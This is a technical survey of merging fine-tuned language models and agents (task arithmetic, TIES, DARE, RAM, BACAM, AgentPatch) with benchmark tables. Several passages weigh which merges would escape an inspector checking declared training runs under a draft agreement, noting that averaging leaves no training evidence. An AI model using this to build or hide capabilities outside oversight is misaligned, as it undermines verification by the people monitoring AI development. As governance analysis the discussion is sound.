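The models in each of Frankle's and Neyshabur's pairs had learned the same task, so their mixture only had to do that task well. A merge of a coding model and a browsing model has to do both tasks well, which requires a further property. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-Tuning* (Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi, 2025) calls this property weight disentanglement, following earlier work. On an input from task $t$, the merged model should behave as if it contained only $\tau_t$, and on inputs from none of the tasks it should behave like the starting model.

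A rough calculation shows when this can happen. For small changes, the output $f$ on an input $x$ is approximately

$$f\Big(x;\ \theta_0+\sum_t\lambda_t\tau_t\Big) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \sum_t \lambda_t\,\tau_t\cdot\nabla f(x;\theta_0),$$

where $\nabla f$ lists how strongly the output responds to each weight. The effects of the task vectors simply add up. The browsing vector leaves coding alone if its term is zero whenever $x$ is a coding problem, in other words if browsing training changed only weights that hardly matter for code. Iurada and colleagues stress that small changes alone do not ensure this. They found that the weights to which a pre-trained model is least sensitive are much the same from task to task, and that specialists trained only on those weights merge with less interference. Developers can train such specialists separately, without sharing any data.

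Ilharco and colleagues suggested a simpler explanation, that task vectors combine successfully because those for different tasks are nearly perpendicular. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because almost any two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with millions of dimensions. It shows that the two changes don't repeat or cancel each other overall, but either change could still affect performance on the other's task.

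Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, proved a sufficient condition for a simplified transformer (the type of network behind language models) with one layer. In their set-up each task is a yes-or-no question. The input is a string of tokens, and the answer depends on whether a certain pattern or its opposite occurs more often. Let $\alpha$ be the similarity between the patterns of two tasks, from −1 to 1. (It has nothing to do with the $\alpha$ in LoRA.) For the merged model $\theta_0+\tau_1+\lambda\tau_2$, the error on both tasks stays small if

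$$\alpha \ge 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \lambda \ge 1-\alpha+\beta,$$

where $\beta$ is a small constant. The error on the first task also has a term that grows as $\lambda\beta$, so $\lambda$ must not be too large. When the tasks are unrelated ($\alpha=0$), the second vector has to go in at about full strength. When they are similar, less will do, because the first vector already does part of the work. When they conflict ($\alpha<0$), no value of $\lambda$ makes both errors small.

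They checked this with an image model that judged whether handwritten digits were odd or even, using colour to make two versions of the task unrelated, similar or contradictory. The best merge scored 3 and 6 percentage points lower than the separate specialists on the two unrelated tasks, 0 and 3 points lower on the similar ones, and 17 and 34 points lower on the contradictory ones. For agents, a contradictory pair might be one model that learned to ask before every purchase and another that learned never to interrupt the user.

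The proof still holds, with slightly larger errors, if a rank-1 approximation replaces each matrix in the task vectors. This fits the evidence that small adapters can hold a skill, but each task in this toy setting depends on only one pattern, while office work depends on many. The proof also doesn't extend to deep networks or to tasks with more than one step.

### Interference in five weights

Even when skills do not conflict as such, their task vectors can get in each other's way. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, describe two ways this happens, and both are visible in a made-up example with three specialists and only five weights. The numbers are changes from the shared starting model, in ten-thousandths:

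| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | +9 | +6 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Web browsing | −1 | −4 | +1 | +8 | −1 |
| Bookkeeping | +1 | +4 | +1 | −1 | +6 |
| **Plain average** | +3 | +2 | +1 | +2 | +2 |
| **TIES** | +9 | +5 | 0 | +8 | +6 |

Weight 1 shows dilution. Coding needs a change of +9, but that weight barely changed in the other two models. Averaging the three models divides the coding change by three, and averaging eight would divide it by eight. Weight 2 shows a sign conflict, because coding and bookkeeping need an increase and browsing needs a decrease. The average change, +2, is too small for coding and bookkeeping and in the wrong direction for browsing.

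Adding the vectors in full ($\lambda=1$) instead of averaging them would restore coding's +9 at weight 1, but it would also triple the change at weight 3, where all three models agree. So developers usually try several values of $\lambda$ in between on test questions and pick one. Yadav and colleagues used 0.4 when they had no such questions, which would make coding's change at weight 1 +3.6.

TIES (short for "trim, elect sign and merge") handles the two problems in three steps:

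1. **Trim.** In each task vector, keep only the largest changes and set the rest to zero. If we keep two out of five here, coding becomes (+9, +6, 0, 0, 0), browsing (0, −4, 0, +8, 0) and bookkeeping (0, +4, 0, 0, +6).
2. **Choose a sign.** For each weight, add up what is left and take the sign of the total. At weight 2 the total is 6 − 4 + 4 = 6, so the sign is positive.
3. **Average.** For each weight, average only the non-zero changes that have the chosen sign. At weight 2 that is (6 + 4)/2 = 5. At weight 1 only coding is left, so it keeps its full +9.

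The developer then multiplies the result by $\lambda$ and adds it to the starting model. Trimming has little effect on performance because most changes in fine-tuning are unimportant. Yadav and colleagues found that specialists keeping only the largest 20% of their changes did about as well as before. TIES gives the majority a clear result at the expense of any specialist that is outvoted. At weight 2, browsing needed −4 but got +5, which is even further off than the average was.

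On seven language tasks with T5-large, a model from 2019, specialists trained separately on each task averaged 88.8%. Merging them by plain averaging of their weights produced a model that scored 59.6%, compared with 73.3% for task arithmetic and 76.9% for TIES. With only two tasks, task arithmetic and TIES kept nearly all of the specialists' performance, while plain averaging lost about 10%. All the methods got worse as the number of tasks grew, and task arithmetic declined faster than TIES.

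Most of the remaining loss seems to come from choosing wrong signs. In another test, which merged small sets of added weights for eleven tasks, TIES scored 66.4%. When Yadav and colleagues took the signs from a model trained on all eleven tasks together, TIES scored 72.0%, close to that model's 73.1%. This shows how much TIES could gain from better signs, but it doesn't provide a practical way to find them, because a model already trained on all the tasks makes merging unnecessary.

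### Dropping most of the change

*Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) uses a different method, DARE ("drop and rescale"), which deletes each entry of a task vector at random with probability $p$ and multiplies the remaining entries by $1/(1-p)$. In the example, if $p$ is one half and only the entries for weights 1 and 3 remain, those entries double and the coding vector becomes (+18, 0, +2, 0, 0).

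Dropping changes by coin toss and doubling the rest is less destructive than it looks, because a layer's output depends on sums over many weights. For an input where the five coding changes simply add up, the original total is 9 + 6 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 16. Keeping only the changes to weights 1 and 3 gives 2 × (9 + 1) = 20, and keeping only the other three gives 2 × (6 − 1 + 1) = 12. The average over all possible coin tosses is exactly 16.

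With five weights the individual totals are still far off, but with thousands the errors largely cancel. If $n$ equal changes all push an output the same way, the typical error as a share of the total is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{(1-p)\,n}}.$$

For $n$ = 4,096, the width of a layer in an eight-billion-weight model, that is about 5% when DARE drops 90% of the changes and 16% when it drops 99%. Similarly, in experiments, Yu and colleagues removed 90% of the changes from fine-tuned models with little effect. At 99%, a mathematics model with 70 billion weights still worked well, but the versions with 7 and 13 billion failed.

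For merging, the attraction is that sparse vectors seldom collide. If DARE drops 90% of two task vectors, both still have an entry at only 1% of the weights. Yu and colleagues merged three specialists based on Llama 2 13B, a Meta model from 2023, with and without this step:

| Model | Following instructions | School mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction specialist | 67.2 | 2.2 | 36.6 |
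| Mathematics specialist | – | 64.2 | – |
| Coding specialist | – | – | 23.8 |
| Instructions + mathematics, task arithmetic | 67.0 | 66.3 | 28.7 |
| All three, task arithmetic | 69.0 | 58.5 | 18.3 |
| All three, task arithmetic with DARE | 69.3 | 56.5 | 23.2 |
| All three, TIES | 65.9 | 62.6 | 22.0 |
| All three, TIES with DARE | 72.5 | 58.0 | 29.3 |

An instruction-following model that could hardly solve any school mathematics became as good at it as a mathematics specialist when the two were merged, and it still followed instructions as well as before. Its coding got worse, though. Adding a coding specialist by task arithmetic produced a model that wrote worse code than either the instruction model or the coding specialist alone. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the coding specialist, which was poor to begin with.

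DARE made less difference than its popularity suggests. When weight changes are simply added together, dropping and rescaling leaves the expected change at every weight the same, so there is no strong reason for the merged model to improve. In the table, some scores rise and others fall. DARE can help TIES more, because the trimming step in TIES can then remove the zeros DARE created instead of small but useful changes. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) adds that random dropping is one of several edits that preserve performance.

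### Results on current language models

The more elaborate merging methods have shown little benefit on newer models. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) tested six methods on four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with three to eight billion weights. For each model, they collected twelve fine-tuned versions published by others, merged random selections of two to twelve, and ran the merged models on 16 standard tests. Only task arithmetic reliably beat both the starting model and every fine-tuned version in the merge, usually by less than 1% on average. TIES scored about the same as the starting model.

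They tested whether a merge improves a model in general, not whether it keeps each specialist's skill. They also multiplied the combined update from TIES by only 0.1, and a model that has barely changed will score like the original. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that merging a random collection of models produces a better one, but it provides little evidence about merging two specialists that a developer has chosen for their skills.

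*Souper-Model* (2025), which comes closer to that case, reports that plain averaging of carefully selected models gave more stable results than TIES or DARE, both of which caused severe losses in areas such as tool use. This is possibly because sign conflicts matter less than TIES assumes. Two unrelated task vectors disagree in sign at about half of their weights, yet Ilharco's pairs kept almost all their accuracy under simple addition. The effect of merging depends on the sum over a whole layer, and deleting the outvoted changes may remove something that a skill needs.

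Nobody can yet predict reliably which merges will work. *Will it Merge?* (Rahamim, Yehudai et al., 2026) reports that models merge better when their fine-tuning covered things the base model already knew well. If that holds for agents, a web-browsing specialist would merge less well when its base model had been bad at browsing. *Demystifying Mergeability* (Zhou, Zhao et al., 2026) found that success depends on the merging method and the partner model as well as on the model itself. The most consistent sign of a good match was that the two tasks would push the weights in similar directions during training. Testing one model alone therefore can't establish how well it will merge with others. *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* (2026) describes the basic understanding of merge conflicts as underdeveloped.

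Almost all the specialists in these experiments learned by imitation or from labelled examples, and most of the tests required a single answer. Merging agents that learned through RL raises further problems.

### What a merge needs

The models need to have the same architecture and to have been fine-tuned from the same base model. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) calls the shared base model perhaps the most critical requirement. Plain averaging uses only the fine-tuned models' weights, but task arithmetic, TIES and DARE also need the base model's weights, which they subtract from those of each fine-tuned model.

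Merging may not work well when models share only a distant ancestor. The coding model WizardCoder descends from Llama 2 through Code Llama, which Meta trained on a further 500 billion tokens of mostly code. WizardCoder's weights usually differ from Code Llama's by less than 0.0002 but often differ from Llama 2's by more than 0.01. When Yu and colleagues used DARE to drop just 10% of the changes from Llama 2, WizardCoder's score on a coding test fell from 63.4% to zero, and they left it out of their merges. This experiment tested DARE rather than merging itself, but Ilharco and colleagues also found that fine-tuning with a high learning rate, which moves the weights further, harms merged models more than individual ones.

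Merging does not require the specialists' training data, a reward, or gradients (which are used in training to adjust each weight). Yu and colleagues merged their models without GPUs. The people who trained the parts don't need to cooperate either. Ilharco and colleagues found 427 compatible models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and improved their own language models slightly by adding task vectors from the best matches. Developers usually need some test questions to choose $\lambda$, though TIES has a fixed recipe for when there are none.

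Some newer merging methods also involve training. *Escaping Optimization Stagnation* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) learns a separate strength for each block of weights and repeats the process several times. When the method learned from labelled examples, the merged image model slightly outperformed the individual specialists on average. Because the method needs data and gradients, it would probably count as a training run under Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, unlike plain averaging.

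## Can separately trained agents be merged into one?

Developers already merge agents trained in separate RL runs, and at least two companies have built computer-operating agents this way. In controlled experiments, specialists trained with RL lose less performance when merged than those trained by imitation, but most of the tests behind that finding require only a single answer. On tasks that take many steps, standard merging methods can destroy most of a skill, and the most effective repair involves more training.

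### Two merged agents in practice

ByteDance Seed's *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes an agent that operates a computer or phone by looking at the screen and then clicking, typing or scrolling. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, started from a model with 230 billion weights, of which 23 billion are active at a time. After a stage of SFT, it trained several copies separately with RL. One copy practised finding information through a web browser, another did general tasks on websites, and another played small browser games. Further copies covered other domains, including work with a terminal and other software tools. The merged model is a weighted average of the copies:

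$$\theta_{merged} = \sum_k \alpha_k\,\theta_k, \qquad \alpha_k \ge 0, \qquad \sum_k \alpha_k = 1$$

Because the shares $\alpha_k$ add up to 1, this is the same as adding the copies' task vectors to their shared starting model with strengths $\alpha_k$.

ByteDance Seed judged that training one model on all the domains at once with RL would be unstable and take too many resources at this scale, because the domains differ in the actions available, the number of steps and the work of running each attempt. Averaging takes almost no resources by comparison. It relies on the property described earlier, that models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint usually have little or no loss barrier between them.

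According to ByteDance Seed, on tasks that need several skills the merged model performs "almost comparably" to the best specialist in each domain. No table or figure in its report supports this. The tables compare UI-TARS-2 with its predecessors, with other companies' agents and, on games, with the model before RL, but they don't include scores for the separate specialists. UI-TARS-2 scored 47.5% on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, up from 43.0% before RL, and 73.3% on AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, up from 64.6%. Without the specialists' scores, though, nobody outside the company can tell how much performance was lost in the merge.

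Ant Group's *UI-Venus-1.5 Technical Report* (2026) does give scores from before and after a merge. Ant Group, the company behind the payment app Alipay, started from Alibaba's Qwen3-VL models, which can read images, and trained them on 10 billion tokens of data about screens and apps. It then used RL to make three specialists. One finds the right place on a screen to click, one browses the web and one operates phones. Ant Group merged them with TIES, which trims small changes and settles sign conflicts. ScreenSpot-Pro tests clicking in professional software, and AndroidWorld tests whole tasks on a phone:

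| Model size | ScreenSpot-Pro, specialist | ScreenSpot-Pro, merged | AndroidWorld, specialist | AndroidWorld, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 59.0% | 57.7% | 59.8% | 55.6% |
| 8 billion | 70.0% | 68.4% | 72.7% | 73.7% |
| 30 billion | 71.0% | 69.6% | 75.5% | 77.6% |

These losses are small. Even the smallest model kept most of its gain from RL on phone tasks, since it had scored only 39.0% before RL. The larger models' gains are too small to mean much, because 2.1 points on AndroidWorld is between two and three of its 116 tasks. Ant Group also tried a plain weighted average on the largest model. The result scored 2.9 points below the specialist on ScreenSpot-Pro and 2.3 points below on AndroidWorld. Ant Group reports no score for the web specialist, so the table covers two of the three skills.

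Most of the specialists in these two systems were already agents, and their RL runs would look agentic to any inspector. The exception is Ant Group's clicking specialist, which learned only to pick the right point on a single screenshot. However, a single run would not reveal the range of tasks the final model can do. For example, the records of ByteDance's game run could contain nothing about browsing or terminals.

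### Imitation and RL compared

Neither company tested whether specialists merge better after RL than after SFT. Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, using mathematics, coding, instruction following, logic puzzles and ranking documents by relevance, none of which are agentic tasks. For each task they trained one specialist by SFT and another by RL, mostly from Llama 3.1 8B. They then merged pairs of specialists trained by the same method and measured how far each specialist's score fell after merging.

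| Merging method | Average loss after SFT | Average loss after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 26% | 17% |
| Task arithmetic | 22% | 8% |
| TIES | 23% | 7% |
| DARE with TIES | 23% | 7% |

Ren and colleagues report SFT losses of 18 to 22%, based on an average score of 61.5 for the unmerged SFT models. But their five task scores average 65.1, so the losses shown here are larger, which strengthens their conclusion.

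Much of the loss from merging came from logic puzzles. Without them, TIES lowered the RL specialists' scores by about 2% and the SFT specialists' by about 11%. RL specialists also lost less than SFT specialists with two other RL algorithms and at other model sizes. The gap was largest for following instructions, where merging with TIES lowered the SFT specialist's score by 36% at 3 billion weights and 18% at 24 billion. The RL specialist lost 5% at 3 billion and nothing at 24 billion.

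To test whether RL models simply tolerate any disturbance better, Ren and colleagues moved each specialist's weights in a random direction, by the same distance as a merge would. This did little harm to the SFT or RL specialists. Moving the weights towards the merged model hurt the SFT specialists but barely affected the RL ones. The damage therefore comes from what the other specialist learned, and RL specialists interfere with each other less.

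They offer three explanations, all about how RL changes the weights. In RL a model learns from text it has just written, so a small adjustment is enough to make the better attempts more likely, whereas in SFT it usually imitates text from elsewhere. For mathematics, the overall size of the task vector was 6.50 after ordinary SFT, 2.36 after SFT on the model's own answers, and 0.78 after RL, a roughly threefold reduction at each step.

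RL updates also tend to fade as the model improves. The training software multiplies each update by the advantage, which is the attempt's reward minus the average reward. For a right-or-wrong reward and a success rate of $p$, the average size of the advantage is

$$\mathbb{E}\,|r-p| = 2p(1-p).$$

That is 0.5 when half the attempts succeed, 0.18 when 90% do and 0.02 when 99% do. SFT updates don't shrink with success in this way, so they keep changing the weights after the model has learned the task. The argument is weaker for agents than for school mathematics, because an agent that still fails half its tasks at the end of training is still receiving full-strength updates.

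Finally, agents trained with RL learn from failed attempts as well as successful ones. When Ren and colleagues excluded failures from training, the specialists averaged 68.8 instead of 73.4 on three tasks, and their scores fell more when they were merged.

### Changes that only one agent made

Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*, worked with three agents that other groups had trained from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using RL. One was trained for coding, one for calling software functions and one for answering questions about very long documents. RL had changed 3.2% of the coding agent's weights by more than 0.00001, compared with 46.2% of the function-calling agent's and 54.3% of the long-document agent's.

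Using the same threshold, Ren and colleagues found that RL changed 21 to 25% of weights on three tasks, while SFT changed 74 to 80%. RL updates therefore tend to be sparser, meaning they leave more weights unchanged, but RL still changed more than half of the long-document agent's weights.

Averaging loses more of what each agent learned when updates are sparse. If only one agent has changed a weight, averaging shrinks that change even though no other agent's change conflicts with it. Yuan and colleagues call this signal dilution. To test it, they took the changes that only one agent had made and added them to the starting model. These changes improved performance on that agent's speciality and did almost no harm elsewhere. When scaled down to a third of their size, as they would be in an average of three agents, they helped much less.

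Their method, Reinforced Agent Merging or RAM, treats each weight according to how many agents changed it. Write $\tau_{t,i}$ for agent $t$'s change to weight $i$, and $n_i$ for the number of agents that changed that weight. The merged change is

$$\tau_{merged,i} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } n_i = 0,\\[2pt] \lambda_t\,\tau_{t,i} & \text{if only agent } t \text{ changed it},\\[2pt] \dfrac{1}{n_i}\displaystyle\sum_{t}\tau_{t,i} & \text{if } n_i \ge 2, \end{cases}$$

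where the sum covers only the agents that changed the weight. If the coding agent alone changed a weight by +9, plain averaging gives +3 and RAM keeps +9. If two agents changed a weight by +6 and +4, plain averaging over three agents gives +3.3 and RAM gives +5.

In the basic version $\lambda_t$ is 1. A second version, RAM+, sets it slightly higher to make up for what an agent loses where it shares weights with others:

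$$\lambda_t = 1 + 0.1 \times \min(\rho_t,\, 2)$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the number of agent $t$'s changed weights that other agents also changed, divided by the number that only agent $t$ changed. Only 6.3% of the weights that the coding agent changed were left unchanged by the others, so its $\rho_t$ is about 15, the cap applies, and $\lambda_t$ is 1.2. For the other two agents, $\lambda_t$ is between 1.1 and 1.15.

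Training on different tasks does not seem to have steered the agents toward separate parts of the network. Of the weights the function-calling agent changed, 41% were changed by no other agent, compared with the 44% expected if each agent had changed its weights at random. For the long-document agent, the share was 48%, compared with 52% expected by chance. For the coding agent, it was a quarter of the 25% expected by chance. Some weights were changed by only one agent mainly because each agent left much of the model unchanged.

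Yuan and colleagues ran twelve tests, four for each speciality. Averaged by speciality, the results were:

| Model | Coding | Calling functions | Long documents | All twelve tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 32.3 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 48.7 |
| Specialist in that field | 40.7 | 73.6 | 78.9 | 64.4 |
| Task arithmetic | 42.1 | 61.6 | 71.1 | 58.3 |
| TIES | 41.5 | 62.4 | 76.2 | 60.0 |
| DARE with task arithmetic | 41.2 | 73.6 | 75.2 | 63.3 |
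| RAM+ | 42.8 | 77.1 | 79.7 | 66.6 |

The paper compares the merged model's score of 66.55 with 57.77 for the best specialist, the long-document agent. This favors the merged model, because the specialist's score is an average over all the tests, including those outside its field. A fairer baseline is 64.4, the average when each specialist takes only the tests in its own field.

The merged model beats that too, by about two points, though half of the gain comes from a single test on which it scored 70.8% and the specialist 58.3%. Those scores are consistent with a test of only 24 questions, with 17 right answers against 14. Yuan and colleagues also report test scores for several strengths of the extra scaling, and 0.1 gave the best result. With no extra scaling, the average was 64.8, almost the same as the specialists' average.

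The coding scores are weak evidence about merging. The long-document agent matched the coding agent's score of 40.8 on the coding tests without any RL on coding, so a merged model could do well on them without keeping anything from the coding agent. The function-calling scores are better evidence because neither of the other two agents came close to the function-calling agent. Task arithmetic and TIES kept only about a third to two fifths of the gain from RL on function calling, while DARE kept all of it and RAM+ slightly exceeded it.

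### Little conflict, but easy to dilute

Ren and colleagues found that RL specialists merge better than SFT specialists, while Yuan and colleagues found that standard merging methods lose much of what RL specialists have learned. These findings are compatible because Ren and colleagues varied the training and kept the merging method the same, whereas Yuan and colleagues varied the merging method and studied only RL specialists.

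Small, sparse weight changes can explain both results. They seldom conflict with another specialist's changes, so RL models have an advantage under any merging method. But averaging an RL model with models that left the same weights alone dilutes its changes and causes an avoidable loss in performance. Ren and colleagues' numbers fit this explanation. Moving from plain averaging to TIES cut the average loss from 17% to 7% for RL specialists, but only from 26% to 23% for SFT specialists. On the logic puzzles, an RL specialist that had scored 85.2 fell to 37.8 under averaging and to 64.6 under TIES.

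TIES avoids some dilution, and so does task arithmetic when the developer adds the changes at close to full strength. So the argument applies mainly to averages whose shares add up to 1, the kind ByteDance used. Dilution may explain why Ant Group got better results from TIES than from a weighted average.

However, no method is reliably best. TIES worked well for Ant Group and for Ren and colleagues, but it failed badly in another experiment with agents.

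### One wrong step

In *AgentPatch*, Shao, Xiong and colleagues (2026) merged three agents that can read images. The agents came from different research groups but all derived from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. One searches for information, one operates phones and computers, and one examines images by zooming and cropping. Across six benchmarks, the specialists averaged 58.9 when each was tested in its own field. Plain averaging of the weights scored 49.3, and TIES scored 22.4, with a zero on one search benchmark. The best standard method was TSVM, which reduces the overlap between the main directions of the task vectors, at 54.5.

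The loss was very uneven:

| Skill | Specialist | Merged with TSVM | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | 49.9 | 47.0 | 49.6 |
| Operating phones and computers | 49.9 | 38.5 | 41.3 |
| Examining images | 77.1 | 78.0 | 79.0 |

Merging hurt the skill that needs the longest chains of dependent steps. Shao and colleagues give examples in which one wrong or missing step made the task fail. In one phone task, both the specialist and a merged model found the right file. The specialist pressed and held it, but the merged model tapped it, which opened a menu of apps that the model never got out of. In another task, the merged model created a note and typed the text correctly, then stopped without saving.

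A rough calculation shows why long tasks are so sensitive to small drops in accuracy. If an agent gets each step right with probability $q$ and cannot recover from a mistake, it completes a task of $n$ steps with probability $q^n$. At 98% per step, it finishes 55% of 30-step tasks, and at 95% it finishes 21%. A merge that lowers single-step accuracy by three points, which would look harmless on a question-and-answer test, can therefore reduce the number of completed tasks by more than half. Real agents recover from some mistakes, so the actual effect will usually be smaller.

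AgentPatch repairs a merged model in two stages. It first takes the weights that only the phone-and-computer specialist had changed and moves them 15% of the way back towards that specialist. This is another remedy for dilution, and it raised the overall score from 54.5 to 56.2. AgentPatch then compares the two models' attempts at the same practice tasks to find the steps where the specialist succeeded and the merged model went wrong. It identifies the neurons that contribute most at those steps, leaves out any that also matter for behaviour the merged model already gets right, and moves the rest 2% of the way towards the specialist, which raised the overall score to 56.6.

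The second stage added little overall, but choosing the right neurons seems to matter. When Shao and colleagues changed randomly chosen neurons as a control, the phone-and-computer score fell to 35.7, below its level before any repair. Even the full repair recovered only about a quarter of the drop in this score caused by the merge.

### When standard merging fails almost completely

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *BACAM*, report much larger losses. They merged four agents descended from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested them on complete tasks. BACAM is their own method. The table also shows the best score on each task from any of 15 other merging methods:

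| Task | Starting model | Specialist | Best other merge | BACAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 0.0% | 78.0% | 39.4% | 77.2% |
| Tool use over several turns | 7.0% | 30.0% | 2.0% | 38.0% |
| Questions that need several searches | 12.5% | 24.3% | 25.1% | 23.8% |
| Household tasks, familiar rooms | 20.7% | 98.6% | 72.1% | 88.6% |
| Household tasks, unfamiliar rooms | 15.7% | 91.0% | 70.2% | 86.6% |

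The other methods scored from 15.2% to 25.1% on searching, so only the best of them kept that skill intact. On shopping, even the best lost about half of the skill, and the worst scored 4.8%. On tool use, all of them did worse than the starting model, which never had the specialist's training. The number of agents merged does not explain the low tool-use scores, because all of these methods scored 2% or less on tool use even when Li and colleagues merged only the shopping and tool-use agents.

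RAM was among the failures, with 1% on tool use and a lower overall average than task arithmetic. Its tool-use specialist was ToolRL, the same published agent that Yuan and colleagues used for function calling, where RAM+ slightly outperformed it. The two merges combined ToolRL with different agents, so the results are not directly comparable. The tests also differed. Yuan and colleagues checked that function calls had the correct form, while Li and colleagues had the agent work through several turns, each depending on the last. Evidently, a merged agent that can still write correct function calls may be unable to complete a task over several turns.

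Results were even worse with Llama 3.1 8B. The specialists averaged 53.3% in their own fields and BACAM reached 49.5%, but the best other method reached only 17.7%, and all the others scored zero on tool use.

BACAM adds agents one at a time. For each weight it learns a gate $g$ between 0 and 1, which sets how far that weight moves from the current merged model towards the new specialist:

$$\theta(g) = \theta_{current} + g \odot (\theta_{new} - \theta_{current})$$

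The symbol $\odot$ means that each weight has its own gate. All the gates start at zero. The software lets the partly merged model attempt tasks, both new and old, and compares its choice of each next token with the choice another model would make at the same point. On the new task that other model is the specialist, and on old tasks it is the merged model from before this round. Training then solves

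$$\min_g\ P(g) \quad \text{subject to} \quad S_\tau(g) \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every old task } \tau,$$

where $P$ measures the remaining difference from the specialist and $S_\tau$ measures how far behaviour on old task $\tau$ has drifted. Comparing the models on the merged model's own attempts is important, because a merged agent gets into situations that the specialist would have avoided. Afterwards the software folds the gates into the weights and leaves an ordinary model of the usual size.

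BACAM needs little practice to merge agents. With 20 attempts per task in each round, it averaged 62.8%, close to the specialists' 64.4%. With one attempt, it averaged 44.0%, still above the best other method's 41.1%. Final averages ranged from 56.0% to 62.8% depending on the order in which agents joined.

However, BACAM is merging only in a loose sense. It has as many adjustable gates as the model has weights, sets them by gradient descent, and needs working practice environments for both old and new tasks. It would very probably count as a training run under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, because it optimises the model's parameters. Someone inspecting the run would find environments, tool calls and an agent acting as teacher. AgentPatch is harder to classify under such a definition, because it uses no gradients but chooses which weights to change based on an agent's attempts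 at tasks.

### Size, number and length

The controlled experiments used models with 3 to 24 billion weights, and all the multi-step experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion. Larger models may merge more easily. In Ren and colleagues' tests, the losses from merging shrank as models grew, and in Ant Group's tests, only the smallest model clearly got worse at phone tasks. If that trend continues, ByteDance's claim about its much larger model is plausible. But Ren and colleagues' tasks were not agentic, and Yuan and colleagues leave open whether sparse updates and the benefits of RAM carry over to models above 70 billion weights.

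Few of these experiments merged more than four agents. Yuan and colleagues warn that as more agents are merged, more of their changes will fall on the same weights, leaving fewer non-overlapping changes for a method like RAM to protect. By the chance calculation above, if every agent changed half the weights at random, a quarter of the weights changed by one agent would be changed by no other in a group of three, compared with one in 512 in a group of ten.

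The tasks were also short. Buying an item, saving a note or putting an object away takes a person a few minutes at most. No controlled study has compared merged agents with their specialists on work that takes hours, where a small loss of reliability at each step would have far more chances to cause a failure.

A shared origin may matter too. Ant Group trained all its specialists from one checkpoint that had already learned a lot about screens and apps, and its merge went well. Shao and colleagues and Li and colleagues merged finished agents from different groups, with different training recipes and action formats, and lost much more performance. No experiment has isolated this factor, but these results suggest that a developer who plans a merge from the start is more likely to succeed than one who combines whatever agents are available.

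### Teaching one model instead

A developer who wants several skills in one model can also use distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce the behaviour of one or more teachers. In the on-policy version, the student attempts a task, and a teacher assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at each point in the attempt. Training then adjusts the student's weights to bring its own probabilities closer to the teacher's. Distillation copies behaviour instead of adding weights, so dilution and sign conflicts do not arise in the same way, but it always requires another training run.

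Bian, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-OPD*, used this method to recover skills that an agent lost during training. They saved 100 checkpoints from one RL run on questions that require searching. The last checkpoint answered 2,808 of the validation questions correctly, but 4,553 had each been answered correctly by at least three checkpoints. The agent had evidently learned to answer many questions and then lost the ability.

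Their method starts with the best checkpoint as the student and uses the others as teachers. At each stage, it picks the teacher that can solve the most problems the student still fails. The student learns only from its own failed attempts, and only on problems where that teacher succeeds more often. This raised average scores on search questions by 2.6 to 7.4 points for three models with 3 to 7 billion weights. Scores also improved in the four other domains they tried, including shopping and household tasks.

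The teachers in this experiment were all earlier versions of the student, so the experiment doesn't show that distillation can combine, say, a shopping agent with a coding agent. BACAM comes closer to showing that, since it also trains a model on its own attempts with a specialist as the teacher. But BACAM can only move each weight to a value between its value in the current model and its value in the specialist, while distillation can move it to any value.

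ByteDance Seed also trained one model on two skills together, doing the same kind of information search with only the screen and with software tools as well. It received half as much training on each skill as a model trained on one alone, yet it outperformed the screen-only model on screen-only tasks. ByteDance Seed concluded that joint training transfers more between skills and that averaging weights takes less computation.

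A developer can therefore make the combination more reliable with more training. That training requires environments and recorded attempts, which an inspector could recognise if the developer declared the run. Plain averaging, TIES and RAM require neither, so they leave no such evidence, but they did worst on long tasks.

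## Can skill trained on one model be added to another that never had the training?

In the merges described so far, each agentic skill came from a model that shared its starting point with the others. UI-TARS-2, for example, averages copies of one checkpoint, each with its own agentic RL. A declared base model with no agentic training would have to get the skill from outside. If training turned model $A$ into $A'$, a developer can try adding the difference to another model, $B$:

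$$\theta_{new} = \theta_B + \lambda\,(\theta_{A'} - \theta_A)$$

This is useful when $B$ is a newer version of $A$, or a sibling that another company fine-tuned. This sum transfers instruction-following and mathematical reasoning with small losses between closely related models, but often does harm between distantly related ones. There is much less evidence on agents, and it comes mostly from short tests of tool use.

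### Reusing a whole course of post-training

Post-training is everything a developer does to a model after pre-training, including SFT and RL. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing*, asked whether a developer could skip it when a new base model arrives. They subtracted the base version of Meta's Llama 3 from its finished Instruct version and added the difference to the base version of Llama 3.1. For the models with 70 billion weights, the scores in per cent were:

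| Test | Llama 3.1 base | Base plus difference | Llama 3 Instruct (donor) | Llama 3.1 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 66.2 | 83.9 | 81.5 | 87.7 |
| School mathematics | 1.3 | 92.3 | 93.3 | 95.4 |
| Competition mathematics | 16.2 | 49.8 | 50.0 | 66.2 |
| Calling functions (BFCL) | – | 77.7 | 76.8 | 77.9 |
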